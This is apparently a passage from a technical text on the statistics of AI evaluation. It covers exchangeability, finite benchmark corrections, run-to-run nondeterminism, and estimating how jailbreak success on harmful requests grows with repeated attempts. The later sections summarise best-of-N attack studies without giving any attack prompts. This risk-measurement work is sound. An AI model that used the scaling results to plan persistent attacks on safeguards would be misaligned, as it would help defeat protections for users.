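|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.04 | 2 points | 0.5 points |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.04 | 2 points | 0.5 points |
| 200 | 500 | 1.6 | 80 points | 26 points |

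For 10 items out of 1,000, the mixture is an excellent approximation. For 200 out of 500, the bound of 1.6 is almost uninformative because the distance can never exceed 2, and even the sharper bound allows large errors. These bounds cover the worst case, however. If the bank's 500 outcomes could be the start of an infinite exchangeable sequence, an exact mixture exists and the distance is zero.

The effect on an average score is easier to calculate. When an evaluator draws items at random from a bank with fixed results, each pair of outcomes has correlation −1/(n − 1). Putting this into the formula for the variance of an average multiplies the binomial variance by

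(n − k)/(n − 1).

Suppose a system answers 70% of a 500-item bank correctly, and an evaluator estimates that figure from 200 random items. The binomial 95% interval is about 6.4 points either way, and the finite population correction reduces this to about 4.9. When only 10 items are sampled from 1,000, the correction narrows the interval by less than half a percent. The same correction applies when scoring a random subset of a large benchmark such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

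The approximation is worse if the record also shows which item produced each outcome. With no limit on the number of possible values, Diaconis and Freedman's bound becomes k(k − 1)/n, and they show that its rate of growth cannot be improved. The birthday problem explains why, since forty draws with replacement from 1,000 items include a repeated item about 55% of the time, while forty draws without replacement never do. For the 0/1 scores alone, the bound is still 0.16.

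A method that works on i.i.d. data can fail because of this difference. In *Online Learning in the Random Order Model*, Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues (2025) study algorithms that repeatedly choose between actions and incur a loss each time. They construct a deliberately contrived algorithm that keeps choosing the first action until one of its loss values repeats, then switches to a sensible strategy. If the losses are i.i.d. draws from T equally likely values, a repeat comes after at most about 2√T rounds on average. On a shuffled list of T different losses, no value repeats, so the algorithm never switches. Bernasconi and colleagues also show how to adapt i.i.d. methods to shuffled lists with little drop in performance, using the fact that averages from both kinds of sampling settle around the same mean.

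### Negative weights

The distribution of every finite exchangeable list can be written exactly as a mixture of i.i.d. distributions if the mixing weights may be negative. For the two draws from the urn, give weight −1/2 to p = 0, weight 2 to p = 1/2 and weight −1/2 to p = 1. The weights add up to 1, and the record 11 gets the correct probability, 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 = 0. The other three records also get the correct probabilities. E. T. Jaynes proved the general result for 0s and 1s, and Kerns and Székely extended it to outcomes of any kind.

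Negative weights cannot express uncertainty about a success rate, because no rate can have a negative probability of being the true one. The weights are also not unique. *On a representation theorem for finitely exchangeable random vectors* (Janson, Konstantopoulos and Yuan, 2014) gives three sets of weights that all reproduce the same two draws. One set puts −5/8 on each of the rates 0 and 1, and 9/8 on each of 1/3 and 2/3.

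The formula also fails beyond the end of the list. If we apply the weights −1/2, 2 and −1/2 to three draws, the record 111 gets a "probability" of 2 × 1/8 − 1/2, or −1/4. This representation therefore doesn't help an evaluator predict further items.

### Benchmarks built to a quota

A curator can recreate the emptying of an urn by building a benchmark to a quota. Suppose the curator wants 100 items of mixed difficulty, selects them so that a reference model answers exactly 50 correctly, and then shuffles the list.

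The reference model's recorded results are now exchangeable, and they have a correlation of −1/99. Each correct answer makes later ones less likely. If the first 60 items include 35 correct answers, the other 40 must include 15, so the chance that the next answer is correct is 37.5%. The rule of succession would give 36/62, or 58%. After 99 items, the last result is certain. The binomial formula puts an error bar of 9.8 points either way on the final score, although every possible order of the items gives exactly 50%. (A fresh run of the reference model could give a different total if its answers vary.)

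The quota also affects other models, because strong and weak models tend to find some of the same items hard. Suppose a new model answers 90% of the items that the reference model passed and 30% of those it failed, and treat each half as a random sample from a large supply of such items. The expected score is 60%. The number of correct answers has variance

50 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 15,

while the binomial formula gives 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24. The true standard error is 3.9 points, compared with the binomial 4.9. After shuffling, any two of the new model's outcomes have a correlation of about −0.004, so this list cannot begin an endless exchangeable sequence. If the new model did equally well on both halves, the quota would have no effect on its error bar.

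A more serious problem is that the curator chose the proportions. If the reference model passed 80% of the candidate items before selection, we would expect the new model to score 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%, or 78%, on the original candidates. The benchmark's 60% underestimates that by 18 points, far more than any correction to the error bar. An evaluator who knows the 80% figure can reweight the two halves, but no one can recover that figure from the shuffled list of scores alone.

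### When the endless supply is harmless

Real data are always finite, but *Connecting classical finite exchangeability to quantum theory* (2023) notes that practitioners still use de Finetti's theorem as an approximation and check the error against the finite bounds. For an evaluator, the quality of the approximation depends mainly on the target population.

If the target is the item bank itself, the error bar depends on the fraction of the bank tested. Testing 5% narrows it by only about 2.5%, which most evaluators can ignore, but testing 40% narrows it by more than a fifth. In a very small bank, drawing without replacement also greatly changes the chances of simple events. If a system passes 5 of 10 items, the chance that 5 items drawn at random without replacement are all passes is 1 in 252, compared with 1 in 32 for independent draws.

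If the evaluator wants the success rate for the wider supply of similar items that the same writers could have produced, the size of the bank does not matter. Suppose the writers stopped at 500 items because their budget ran out, and would otherwise have continued in the same way. A random 200 of those items can then be treated as the first 200 of an endless sequence. The evaluator should keep the full binomial error bar, because the finite-bank correction would overstate the precision.

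A quota is a problem for a list of any length if the evaluator uses the whole list. With 10,000 items and exactly 5,000 failures by the reference model, the correlation between two of its outcomes is only about −0.0001, but the total number of failures cannot vary. The model's outcomes on ten items drawn from that list would be almost independent.

An evaluator can rarely tell from the scores of one run whether the items came from a quota or an unrestricted supply, because a total of 50 out of 100 fits both. *Modeling Sums of Exchangeable Binary Variables* (2020) describes the assumption that a finite set belongs to an infinite exchangeable sequence as critical but impossible to verify. Records from many separately built lists could reveal negative correlation, but most benchmarks exist in only one version. The evaluator therefore has to ask the curator how the list was made, and especially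 whether anyone fixed the number of items that some model had to pass or fail.

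## Grounds for judging items or attempts exchangeable

An evaluator can look for a reason to treat a list's items as exchangeable by asking how the list was made. The four main kinds of reason support different conclusions.

| Ground | What must be true | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Someone drew the tested items at random from a defined pool | Conclusions about the whole pool |
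| Random ordering | Someone shuffled a fixed list | Conclusions about the rest of that list from the part already run |
| Repeating mechanism | The same process, without memory, produces every outcome | Predictions for as long as the process stays the same |
| No distinguishing information | The evaluator knows nothing relevant that sets one outcome apart from another | That evaluator's own predictions, until they learn more |

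Sampling and shuffling can leave a record, such as a saved random seed, that other people can check. An evaluator who cites a repeating mechanism is making a claim about how outcomes arise, and one who cites a lack of information is describing their own knowledge.

### Sampling from a defined pool

Suppose a company logs 5,000 user requests in March, and an evaluator uses a random number generator to choose 400 of them to test. Every ordered selection of 400 requests is equally probable, so the 400 outcomes are exchangeable with each other and with those the other 4,600 requests would have produced. This holds even if the log contains many near-duplicates or the requests get harder towards the end of the month. If the system mishandles 24 of the 400, the evaluator can estimate a rate of 6% for the whole log, plus or minus 2.2 points after the finite population correction.

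April's requests had no chance of selection, so the evaluator needs a separate argument to apply the 6% to them, such as that users ask for much the same things every month. Few red-team campaigns can use random sampling, because attackers make up their attempts as they go and there is no list of possible attempts to draw from.

### A mechanism that repeats itself

The mathematician John Kerrich tossed a coin 10,000 times and got 5,067 heads. Freedman (1995), in *Issues in the Foundations of Statistics*, uses this record to illustrate a chance process that has its own probability of heads. The tosses can be judged exchangeable on physical grounds, because the same coin is tossed the same way each time and earlier tosses don't affect later ones. Since Kerrich could have kept tossing this way indefinitely, the same grounds also support the infinite sequence that de Finetti's theorem requires.

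Some evaluation items come from a comparable process. For example, a program that fills a template with random numbers can produce any number of arithmetic questions, all from the same distribution.

If such a program discards repeated questions, each question depends on the earlier ones, and the questions can stop being exchangeable. Suppose it produces question A with probability 50%, B with 30% and C with 20%, but discards any question it has already produced. The chance of getting A and then B is 0.5 × 0.3/0.5, or 30%. The chance of B and then A is 0.3 × 0.5/0.7, or about 21%. The two orders have different probabilities, so the questions are not exchangeable. Common questions tend to come early, so if they are also the easy ones, scores will fall along the list even though nobody sorted it.

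Human writers and attackers remember what they have done, so this ground is much weaker for them than for a program or a coin.

### Shuffling a fixed list

A team writes 300 items, starting with easy ones and making them harder as it goes. The system under test always gives the same answer to the same item. It gets 90 of the first 100 items right, 60 of the next 100 and 30 of the last 100, for a total of 180 out of 300, or 60%. The table compares what an evaluator would find using the original order and using a shuffled order.

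| | Order of writing | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the first 100 items run | 90% | 60% on average, usually between 52% and 68% |
| Score on the other 200 items | 45% | 60% on average |
| Score on all 300 items | 60% | 60% |
| Expected score on the team's next item | 30% or lower | 30% or lower |

Shuffling makes a large difference to an evaluator who stops after 100 items. Running the items in the order they were written, the evaluator would report 90%, with a binomial interval of about 6 points either way, and would be badly wrong about the rest of the list. After the shuffle, the first 100 items are a random sample of the 300. Shuffling also helps if the developer updates the system halfway through a run, since the old version no longer receives all the easy items.

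When someone runs the whole list, the shuffle leaves the same 180 answers correct, so the score is no better as evidence about items outside the list than it was before.

The shuffled list stops being exchangeable once we add the team's next item, number 301, to the end. In an exchangeable list, every position has the same chance of a correct answer, but here the chance is 60% in positions 1 to 300 and perhaps 25% in position 301. The shuffle randomised only the order of the existing 300 items, so item 301 could not have appeared in any other position. The shuffle gives even less reason to judge items by a different team exchangeable with these, because that team might have chosen other topics.

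Shuffling makes a benchmark's items exchangeable even if the benchmark is useless. If the team had copied one question 300 times, the list would be exchangeable in any order, but the system would score either 0% or 100%, and neither score would be a good estimate of its success rate on questions in general.

Shuffling can also destroy evidence. The fall from 90% to 30% is a good reason to expect less than 60% on the team's next items, but someone who receives only the shuffled list cannot see it. Freedman gives the example of 20 coin tosses that alternate, starting with tails. Half are heads, but the pattern suggests that the next toss will be tails. Shuffling the tosses would preserve only the proportion of heads. Curators should therefore save each item's original position.

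Exchangeability from a shuffle also depends on not knowing how the shuffle came out. Suppose the first 100 shuffled items include 40 easy, 33 medium and 27 hard ones. An evaluator who knows this should expect a score of about 64% on them, and can correct for the imbalance by weighting the three kinds equally. Lindley (1982), in *The Role of Randomization in Inference*, makes a similar argument about medical and agricultural experiments. Once the experimenter knows which patients received the treatment, it no longer matters to the analysis that a random device chose them. Lindley thinks the allocation needs to be unconnected with anything that affects the outcome, and that randomisation is just a convenient way to achieve this. He advises experimenters to inspect a random allocation and draw another if it looks unbalanced.

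### Learning who wrote the items

Draper (2017), in *Classical and Bayesian Inference*, bases exchangeability on a lack of information. If you know nothing relevant that distinguishes one heart-attack patient from another, relabelling the patients doesn't change your uncertainty about who will die.

Evaluators usually know something that distinguishes one item from another. Even a bare list in its original order carries some information, because authors often begin with easy items and neighbouring items may share a topic. Evaluators also know which outcomes are past and which are future, so even if they cannot tell the 300 tested items apart, they can still tell them from the questions that users will ask next month.

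In *Bayesianism*, De Finetti (1974) complains that statisticians name a "species" of events, call the individual events "trials" and then feel free to consider them equally probable. He wanted people to weigh every relevant circumstance case by case. By that standard, calling 300 items "reasoning questions" does not justify treating them as exchangeable.

Suppose an evaluator has only the scores for 300 items and then learns who wrote each one. The system got 150 of the first writer's 200 items right and 30 of the second writer's 100. Before seeing the names, the evaluator might have given any further item a 60% chance of a correct answer. Now the chance is about 75% for an item by the first writer and 30% for one by the second. The items may still be exchangeable within each writer's group but not across the groups, which is called *partial exchangeability*. Judging all 300 items exchangeable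 was reasonable without the names, and the evaluator is right to stop doing so after seeing them.

Freedman gives an airline example of the same problem. United Airlines Flight 140 from San Francisco to Philadelphia landed on time on 192 of 365 days, or 53%. That is the right probability for a day picked at random from the record, but not for a passenger flying on the Friday before Christmas.

Lindley and Novick (1981), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, treat this as the central problem of statistics. They describe inference as a step from a sample or population to a new individual, and they rely on exchangeability, or R. A. Fisher's related idea of a subpopulation, to connect the two. Lindley repeats an example from their paper in which the choice of group reverses the conclusion:

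| Patients | Deaths with treatment | Deaths without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Men | 12 of 30 (40%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Women | 8 of 10 (80%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |

A doctor who considers a new patient exchangeable with all the earlier ones would recommend the treatment, but one who looks at men and women separately would advise against it for both. The overall figures are misleading because most treated patients were men, who died less often than women with or without treatment. If men and women are equally common and the new patient's treatment does not depend on sex, Lindley's formula gives a 60% risk of death with treatment and 50% without.

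The same numbers could come from a red-team campaign in which the treatment is a patch, a death is a successful attack, and the men and women are novice and expert attackers. The patched system then looks safer only because novices made 30 of the 40 attempts on it. If the evaluator had randomly assigned attempts to the patched and unpatched versions, such a large imbalance would have been unlikely.

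### Known differences and exchangeable groups

No two items are alike in every respect, so exchangeability might seem impossible to anyone who looks closely enough. In 1972, the statistician Oscar Kempthorne questioned on similar grounds whether analysts could realistically treat schools as exchangeable when records showed wide differences between them.

Exchangeable things do not have to be identical. An evaluator may know that some writers produce harder items than others, but not which ones. The success rates on different writers' items can then be exchangeable, even though items by different writers are not exchangeable with each other. This leads to a *hierarchical model*, in which each writer's rate comes from a common distribution and the outcomes on that writer's items depend on the rate. This hierarchical model moves the estimate for a writer with only a few items towards the overall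 average, and moves it further if the writers seem to vary little.

If the evaluator has more information, such as each writer's experience, they can include it in the model as a predictor. The judgement of exchangeability then applies to the differences that experience does not explain. Similarly, if scores fall steadily along a list, the evaluator can model the trend and treat the deviations from it as exchangeable.

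Every statistical method that learns from past results makes an assumption like this at some level. An evaluator who considered each item unique in every relevant way would have no basis for predicting the result on the next one.

### Freedman and the subjectivists

De Finetti hoped that exchangeability would better justify this kind of prediction. In *Bayesianism*, he says that his aim was to present induction as natural reasoning about observable facts, without "metaphysical" entities such as an unknown true probability. His example is Pólya's urn. A mixture model gives the urn's draws a hidden constant success rate, but the urn contains no such constant. The rate is the limit that the urn's composition would approach if balls were added endlessly, which would eventually take more balls than there are atoms in the world. De Finetti considers the rate a useful fiction. Two people can discuss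 whether the order of the draws matters without believing that the rate exists.

Freedman was an *objectivist*, meaning that he took probabilities to be properties of the systems under study. He admired the theorem but denied that it could justify a claim about the world, because its conditions concern only a person's prior opinion. If that opinion is exchangeable, the theorem proves that the person already believes the share of successes will approach a limit. Anyone who dislikes this consequence can revise the opinion without changing anything else in the world. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had described the theorem as showing that subjective probabilities are a weighted average of possible objective ones. Freedman replied that the supposedly objective probabilities are just as subjective as the prior.

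In a later passage of his essay, reproduced in the blog post *Frequentists vs Bayesians* (2008), Freedman extends the criticism to his own side. To justify expecting the future to be like the past, objectivists assume i.i.d. errors and subjectivists adopt an exchangeable prior. Freedman thinks both answer the question "in form if not in substance", and that neither has done the hard work of checking the model.

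Wagenmakers and colleagues are more optimistic and describe the theorem as a solution to David Hume's problem of induction, which is how to justify the belief that the future will resemble the past. Under mild conditions, someone who starts from exchangeability will come to expect the observed frequency to continue. Freedman could accept the mathematics and still object that a person who judges future outcomes exchangeable with past ones has already assumed the resemblance.

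Freedman is right on this point. For an infinite sequence, exchangeability and the conditional i.i.d. model are equivalent, so any evidence for one is evidence for the other. Draper, who favours Bayesian methods, reaches much the same conclusion. He notes that extending a judgement of exchangeability from the observed patients to an infinite sequence is just like treating them as a random sample from a population, and that frequentists and Bayesians find it equally hard to say which population that is.

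Subjectivists put the question better by asking whether a prediction would change if items 12 and 212 swapped places. The person who wrote the items can answer that, whereas it is hard for anyone but a statistician to say whether the outcomes are i.i.d. given an unknown rate. Draper, Hodges and colleagues (1993) argue in *Exchangeability and Data Analysis* that judgements of similarity are more basic than judgements of probability and underlie all statistical work, even when it involves no probability model. An evaluator can use the swap question to find out which columns of the data matter, under any interpretation of probability.

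Freedman also asks why one person's opinion should carry weight with anyone else. Bayesians often reply that people with different priors come to agree as data accumulate, and Lindley says that only extended experimentation can settle disputes about exchangeability. But more data of the same kind may not be enough. If one evaluator thinks that next year's attackers will resemble this year's and another doesn't, 10,000 more attempts by this year's attackers won't settle their disagreement, because that requires attempts by new people.

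### What the dispute changes in practice

An evaluator gets almost the same numbers whether they treat a success rate as a physical property or as a feature of someone's opinion. With 30 successes in 1,000 attempts, the usual binomial interval and the Bayesian interval from a uniform prior are both about 2.1 percentage points wide. Lehmann (2012), in *Foundational Issues in Statistics*, responds to Freedman from a working investigator's position and finds that the boundaries between the schools of statistics are less sharp in practice than the heated debate suggests.

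The prior matters more when the data are one-sided, as they were after 200 failed attempts. Lindley compares 20 births in a maternity unit, all boys, with 20 tosses of a thumb tack, all landing point up. He might judge each sequence exchangeable. Yet he puts the chance of another point up at nearly 100% and the chance of another boy at a little over 51%, because the long-run share of boys is well known. People who agree about exchangeability can therefore make very different predictions.

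Objectivists and subjectivists both have to decide who or what they want to generalise to, and this decision usually has the largest effect. In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts by one team, allowing for a small correlation between attempts more than tripled the margin of error. Switching from frequentist to Bayesian methods would not have revealed this.

Berger (1997), in *Discussion of David Freedman's "Some Issues in the Foundations of Statistics"*, agrees with Freedman that people too often accept models blindly but doubts that there is any real substitute for modelling. Evaluators who use a count of past successes to predict the next attack assume that the future will resemble the past in some way, whether or not they say so.

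### Items that someone invented

Many benchmarks consist of questions that a team wrote rather than sampled at random, and others consist of whatever material was at hand. Stanford AIMS Lab criticises benchmark builders for relying on convenience samples of existing data instead of starting from a specification of the domain. In either case, statisticians may imagine a population that the items could have come from, as Miller does with his super-population of questions.

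Draper shows how hard it is to choose the population that a sample represents. He considers about 400 heart-attack patients at one hospital between 2006 and 2009. They might represent the patients who would have come in those years if events had gone differently, all such patients at the hospital between 2000 and 2015, or patients at similar hospitals in California. He finds none of these options entirely compelling.

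The team with 300 items has a similar choice. It can take the items to represent others it might have written from the same instructions, its own future items, or other teams' items. The binomial formula gives 60%, plus or minus 5.5 points, in all three cases, but the actual uncertainty differs greatly between them. Even in the first case, the team has to decide what to hold fixed. If the instructions always call for 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard items, the margin should be 4.8 points, because the mix of difficulties cannot vary.

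An imagined population still helps an evaluator judge how much scores could vary by chance. If two systems score 60% and 62% on the list, the evaluator can reasonably doubt that the second is better, because a slightly different set of questions from the same team might have reversed the order.

An evaluator who defines the population as "questions like these" cannot be contradicted, because for any list of items one can imagine a population of which it would be a typical sample. Even one question copied 300 times is typical of a population that contains only that question. The definition therefore cannot show that the items resemble anything outside the list, including the questions that users will ask.

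The team can produce part of the imagined population by writing more items. Suppose it writes 50 new ones to the same instructions and the system gets 20 right. That score of 40% is about 2.7 standard errors below the 60% on the original list under the i.i.d. model, so the evaluator should doubt that the old and new items are exchangeable. A score near 60% would support applying the original result to further items by that team. To find out whether the result applies to another team's items, the evaluator would need to ask another team to write some.

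## Repeated attempts with the same prompt

The conditional i.i.d. model fits best when a tester sends one prompt to one system repeatedly. The tester can make as many further attempts as they like, so they don't have to imagine a population of similar questions.

A language model builds its response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a random number generator picks one according to those probabilities. The response therefore depends only on the prompt, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the settings and the random numbers. If the tester keeps the prompt, weights and settings fixed, starts each attempt in a fresh conversation and uses independent random numbers for each, the responses are i.i.d. by construction. The verdicts are also i.i.d. if the judge scores each response separately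 and in the same way. The success rate p is the probability that the random numbers produce a response the judge passes.

This p depends on the whole set-up, not just the model. One important setting is the *temperature*, which controls how strongly the random choice favours the most probable tokens. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested coding agents (systems that use tools over many steps) on 500 fixed software tasks. One agent solved 31.4% of the tasks on average at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

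If a program randomly alters the wording of a request for each attempt, the outcomes are still i.i.d. as long as it uses the same random procedure every time and ignores earlier results. Attackers who change their attempts based on earlier results do not meet that condition.

### What breaks the model

Several ordinary features of online services can break the i.i.d. model without the tester noticing:

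- *Memory.* A system that keeps the earlier conversation, or stores notes about the user, may treat the tenth request differently from the first. With agents, files or web pages left over from one run can affect the next.
- *Silent updates.* If the provider changes the system after attempt 50 and p falls from 10% to 2%, a record of 100 attempts will average 6%, which is not the rate of either version.
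- *Account blocking.* Suppose p is 10% and the provider blocks the account after 20 attempts. A tester who logs the next 80 refused connections as failures should expect a rate of 2%.
- *Stored responses.* To save computing time, a provider may keep a response and return it whenever the same prompt arrives again.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) assume that repeated runs are independent, and they list stored responses and changes in the provider's servers as threats to that assumption. They sent all the runs of a problem in one batch and did not know the order in which the provider processed them, so they could not have detected drift over time.

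The tester's stopping rule can also bias the estimated success rate, even when the attempts are i.i.d. Many testers move on to the next prompt after the first success. If p is 10% for every prompt, and the tester calculates the share of successful attempts for each prompt and then averages those shares, the expected result is about 26%. The average is too high because prompts that happen to succeed on the first attempt each contribute a share of 100%. Dividing total successes by total attempts nearly removes this bias, provided that all the prompts have the same p.

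### Copies from a deterministic system

At a temperature of 0, the system always picks the most probable token, so in principle every attempt gives the same response. The record for one prompt is then all 0s or all 1s, and attempts after the first add no information. Like the results on one question copied 300 times, these outcomes are exchangeable, with a mixing distribution that puts all its weight on p = 0 and p = 1.

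When the correlation is 1, the earlier formula for correlated outcomes gives a standard error of √(p(1 − p)) however many attempts the tester makes. The *effective sample size*, meaning the number of independent outcomes that would give the same precision, is therefore 1. If a tester runs 100 prompts ten times each on a deterministic system and treats the results as 1,000 independent outcomes, the error bar for new prompts will be too narrow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

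Even at a temperature of 0, commercial systems seldom give identical responses to the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to the load on the server. Computers round off each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen, after which the responses diverge. A blog post, *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, reports that the company's researchers got 80 different responses to 1,000 identical requests, all matching for the first 102 tokens. According to a forum discussion of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the same test gave a single response once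 the researchers used code that avoids the problem.

This variation does not come from independent random numbers. Two attempts under the same load produce identical responses, and attempts made a minute apart may share a load more often than those made a week apart. If so, the attempts are not exchangeable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and version of the GPUs can also change responses, so a tester who wants fixed settings has to fix these too.

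The differences are large enough to change scores. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web-development tasks, or 11.5%, switched between pass and fail across two runs of the same model at a temperature of 0. Identical runs would have produced no switches, and deciding each result by a fair coin toss would have produced about 490. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times and found that its overall score varied at least as much at a temperature of 0 as at the usual settings.

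### Differences between prompts

Repeated attempts are i.i.d. only when the prompt is fixed. The success probability p varies across prompts, so results on the same prompt are more alike than results on different prompts.

Zhou and colleagues measured how much. They ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems, at a fairly low temperature of 0.3. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five. The correlation between two runs on the same problem is

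ρ = Var(p) / (Var(p) + E(p(1 − p))),

where the variance and the average are over problems. The median across models was 0.74.

If N problems get R runs each, the variance of the overall score is

(Var(p) + E(p(1 − p))/R) / N.

As in the two-version example, more runs shrink only the second term. The first term drops out if only the 99 problems themselves are of interest. Zhou and colleagues calculate that for the median model, even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval for new problems by only 14%. Each model's 495 runs give about as much information about new problems as 124 independent outcomes would.

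When Zhou and colleagues applied the binomial formula to all 495 runs, the interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed list. With the correct intervals for new problems, they could not tell the two models apart in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking.

They conclude that most of the budget should go on extra problems. Repetition becomes worthwhile when new problems are expensive. On their benchmark, five runs per problem would be best if writing and checking a problem cost about 88 times as much as one run. But two or three runs per problem are useful in any case, because ρ can't be estimated from a single run of each.

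Agents may be less consistent than models that answer in a single step. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one agent five times on each of 32 scenarios. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. The experimenters picked a middling model that would show variation, so other models may be more consistent.

Differences between tasks also explain why scores on a fixed list can vary less between runs than the binomial formula suggests, since tasks that an agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails add almost nothing to the variation. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents averaged 34.4% on the 500 tasks. The formula gives a standard deviation of 2.1 points between runs for that average, but the actual figure was 1.5. Even so, the highest and lowest single-run scores for the same agent in the same setting differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on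 the agent and setting.

### At least one success in k attempts

An attacker who can try many times may need only one success. For a single prompt, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For a prompt picked at random from a set, we average the chance of failure over the prompts:

1 − E[(1 − p)^k].

The averaging over prompts has to come after raising to the power k. Suppose p is 0.1 for half the prompts and 0.001 for the other half, so the mean rate is 5.05%. The last column of this table shows the result when a tester uses the mean rate for every prompt.

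| Attempts per prompt | Success on a prompt with p = 0.1 | Success on a prompt with p = 0.001 | Average over prompts | Using the mean rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5.05% | 5.05% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 1.0% | 33.1% | 40.4% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 4.9% | 52.2% | 92.5% |
| 500 | 100% | 39.4% | 69.7% | 100% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 95.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

After 50 attempts, almost all the weak prompts have succeeded and almost none of the others have. The pooled calculation gives 92.5% because it treats every prompt as moderately weak. Pooling always overstates the chance of success when p varies and k is more than 1, since (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p.

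Failures on a prompt are evidence that its success probability p is low. The first attempt on a random prompt has a 5.05% chance of success. After 50 failures, the prompt almost certainly belongs to the harder half, and the next attempt has about a 0.15% chance of success.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that using the mean rate is correct if the attacker picks a new request at random for every attempt. The 50 attempts then involve 50 separate draws of p, so the outcomes are i.i.d. with a success rate of 5.05%, and the chance of at least one success is 92.5%. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether the attacker will keep trying one request or move between many.

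#### Estimating the chance from a record

A tester who has made m attempts on a prompt, with c successes, could put c/m into the formula in place of p. A better estimate for k attempts, where k is at most m, is

1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of m. The fraction is the probability that k attempts drawn from the record without replacement are all failures. This is the urn from the finite version of de Finetti's theorem. The estimate is right on average whenever the attempts on that prompt are exchangeable, even if they are not independent.

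With 2 successes in 10 attempts, the estimate for five attempts is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The simple formula gives 67% with a success rate of 0.2. Its estimate is too low on average because (1 − c/m)^k tends to overstate the chance of failure when c/m is uncertain.

Bjarnason and colleagues applied the urn estimate to their agents. The agent that averaged 34.4% solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5% of tasks in all five. If every task had the same 34.4% success rate, those figures would be 87.9% and 0.5%. The difference is strong evidence that p varies greatly between tasks.

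### Why the average follows a power law

Researchers who gave language models many attempts at each problem, or made many attempts at each harmful request, had found that the average failure rate falls as a power of k, the number of attempts. This seemed odd because the formula for a single prompt gives an exponential fall. At p = 1%, for instance, every 69 extra attempts halve the chance that all attempts have failed. Under a power law with exponent 0.5, the total number of attempts must quadruple to halve the share of prompts on which every attempt has failed.

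In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) resolved the puzzle. They found that the failure rate did fall exponentially with repeated attempts on each of 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. The power law comes from averaging over prompts with very different success rates.

After k attempts, the prompts that have not yet succeeded are mostly those with p below about 1/k. So the average failure rate depends on how many prompts have such low rates. Suppose that near zero, the density of p across prompts is approximately C × p^(b − 1), for some positive constants C and b. The share of prompts with p below 1/k is then about (C/b) × k^(−b), which already has the form of a power law. The exact calculation gives an average failure rate of approximately

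C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

for large k, where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild regularity conditions. The average follows a power law with exponent b only if the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b − 1).

The formula is easy to check for the uniform distribution. The density is constant, so b = 1 and C = 1, and the formula gives a failure rate of about 1/k. The exact answer is 1/(k + 1), the same as the chance of drawing black k times in a row from Pólya's urn.

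The average failure rate of one model in their data, Llama 3 8B, fell faster than a power law. The theory accounts for this exception, because every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no large group of requests with success rates close to zero.

The average failure rate on a fixed list of prompts cannot follow a power law forever. Among 159 requests, some request has the lowest positive p, and once k is large enough, the average failure rate falls exponentially at a rate that depends on that p. The half-and-half example behaves this way after about 50 attempts, when only the prompts with p = 0.001 are left. The theorem describes a large supply of prompts, and the curve for a real benchmark can follow the theorem's prediction only over a range of k.

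Testers also cannot measure the part of the distribution that matters most. With 100 attempts on each request, they cannot tell a rate of 1 in 1,000 from a rate of 1 in 100,000. Schaeffer and colleagues instead count the requests whose measured rates fall in the lowest bin, from zero to 1/n for n attempts, and fit a smooth distribution that puts the same share of requests in that bin. On simulated data, the relative error in the exponent was roughly a tenth of what they got by fitting a line to the curve. The method still assumes that the fitted shape is right below the limit of measurement.

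### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues use the same idea to predict the results of attack campaigns much longer than the one observed. They assume that p has a *beta distribution* across requests. This is a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, with two parameters, α and β, and it includes the uniform distribution. Given p, they treat all attempts on a request as i.i.d. The average failure rate after k attempts then has an exact formula:

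E[(1 − p)^k] = [Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + k)] / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + k)].

For large k this is approximately a constant times k^(−α), a power law in which α takes the place of b.

Their preferred method estimates α from the number of successes on each request, then starts from the observed result and extends it along the power law. If n is the number of attempts already made on each request and F is the share of requests that have not succeeded, the predicted share after k attempts is

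F × (n/k)^α.

Suppose 100 attempts each have failed on 40% of requests and α is 0.3. The predicted share of requests with no success after 1,000 attempts is 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or 20%, so the success rate rises from 60% to 80%.

They tested this on 159 harmful requests, using all 12 combinations of three attack methods, two target models and two judges. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true success rates. They then drew 100 of those attempts per request to predict the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. The beta method had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple estimate, which substitutes each request's observed success rate for p in 1 − (1 − p)^1000.

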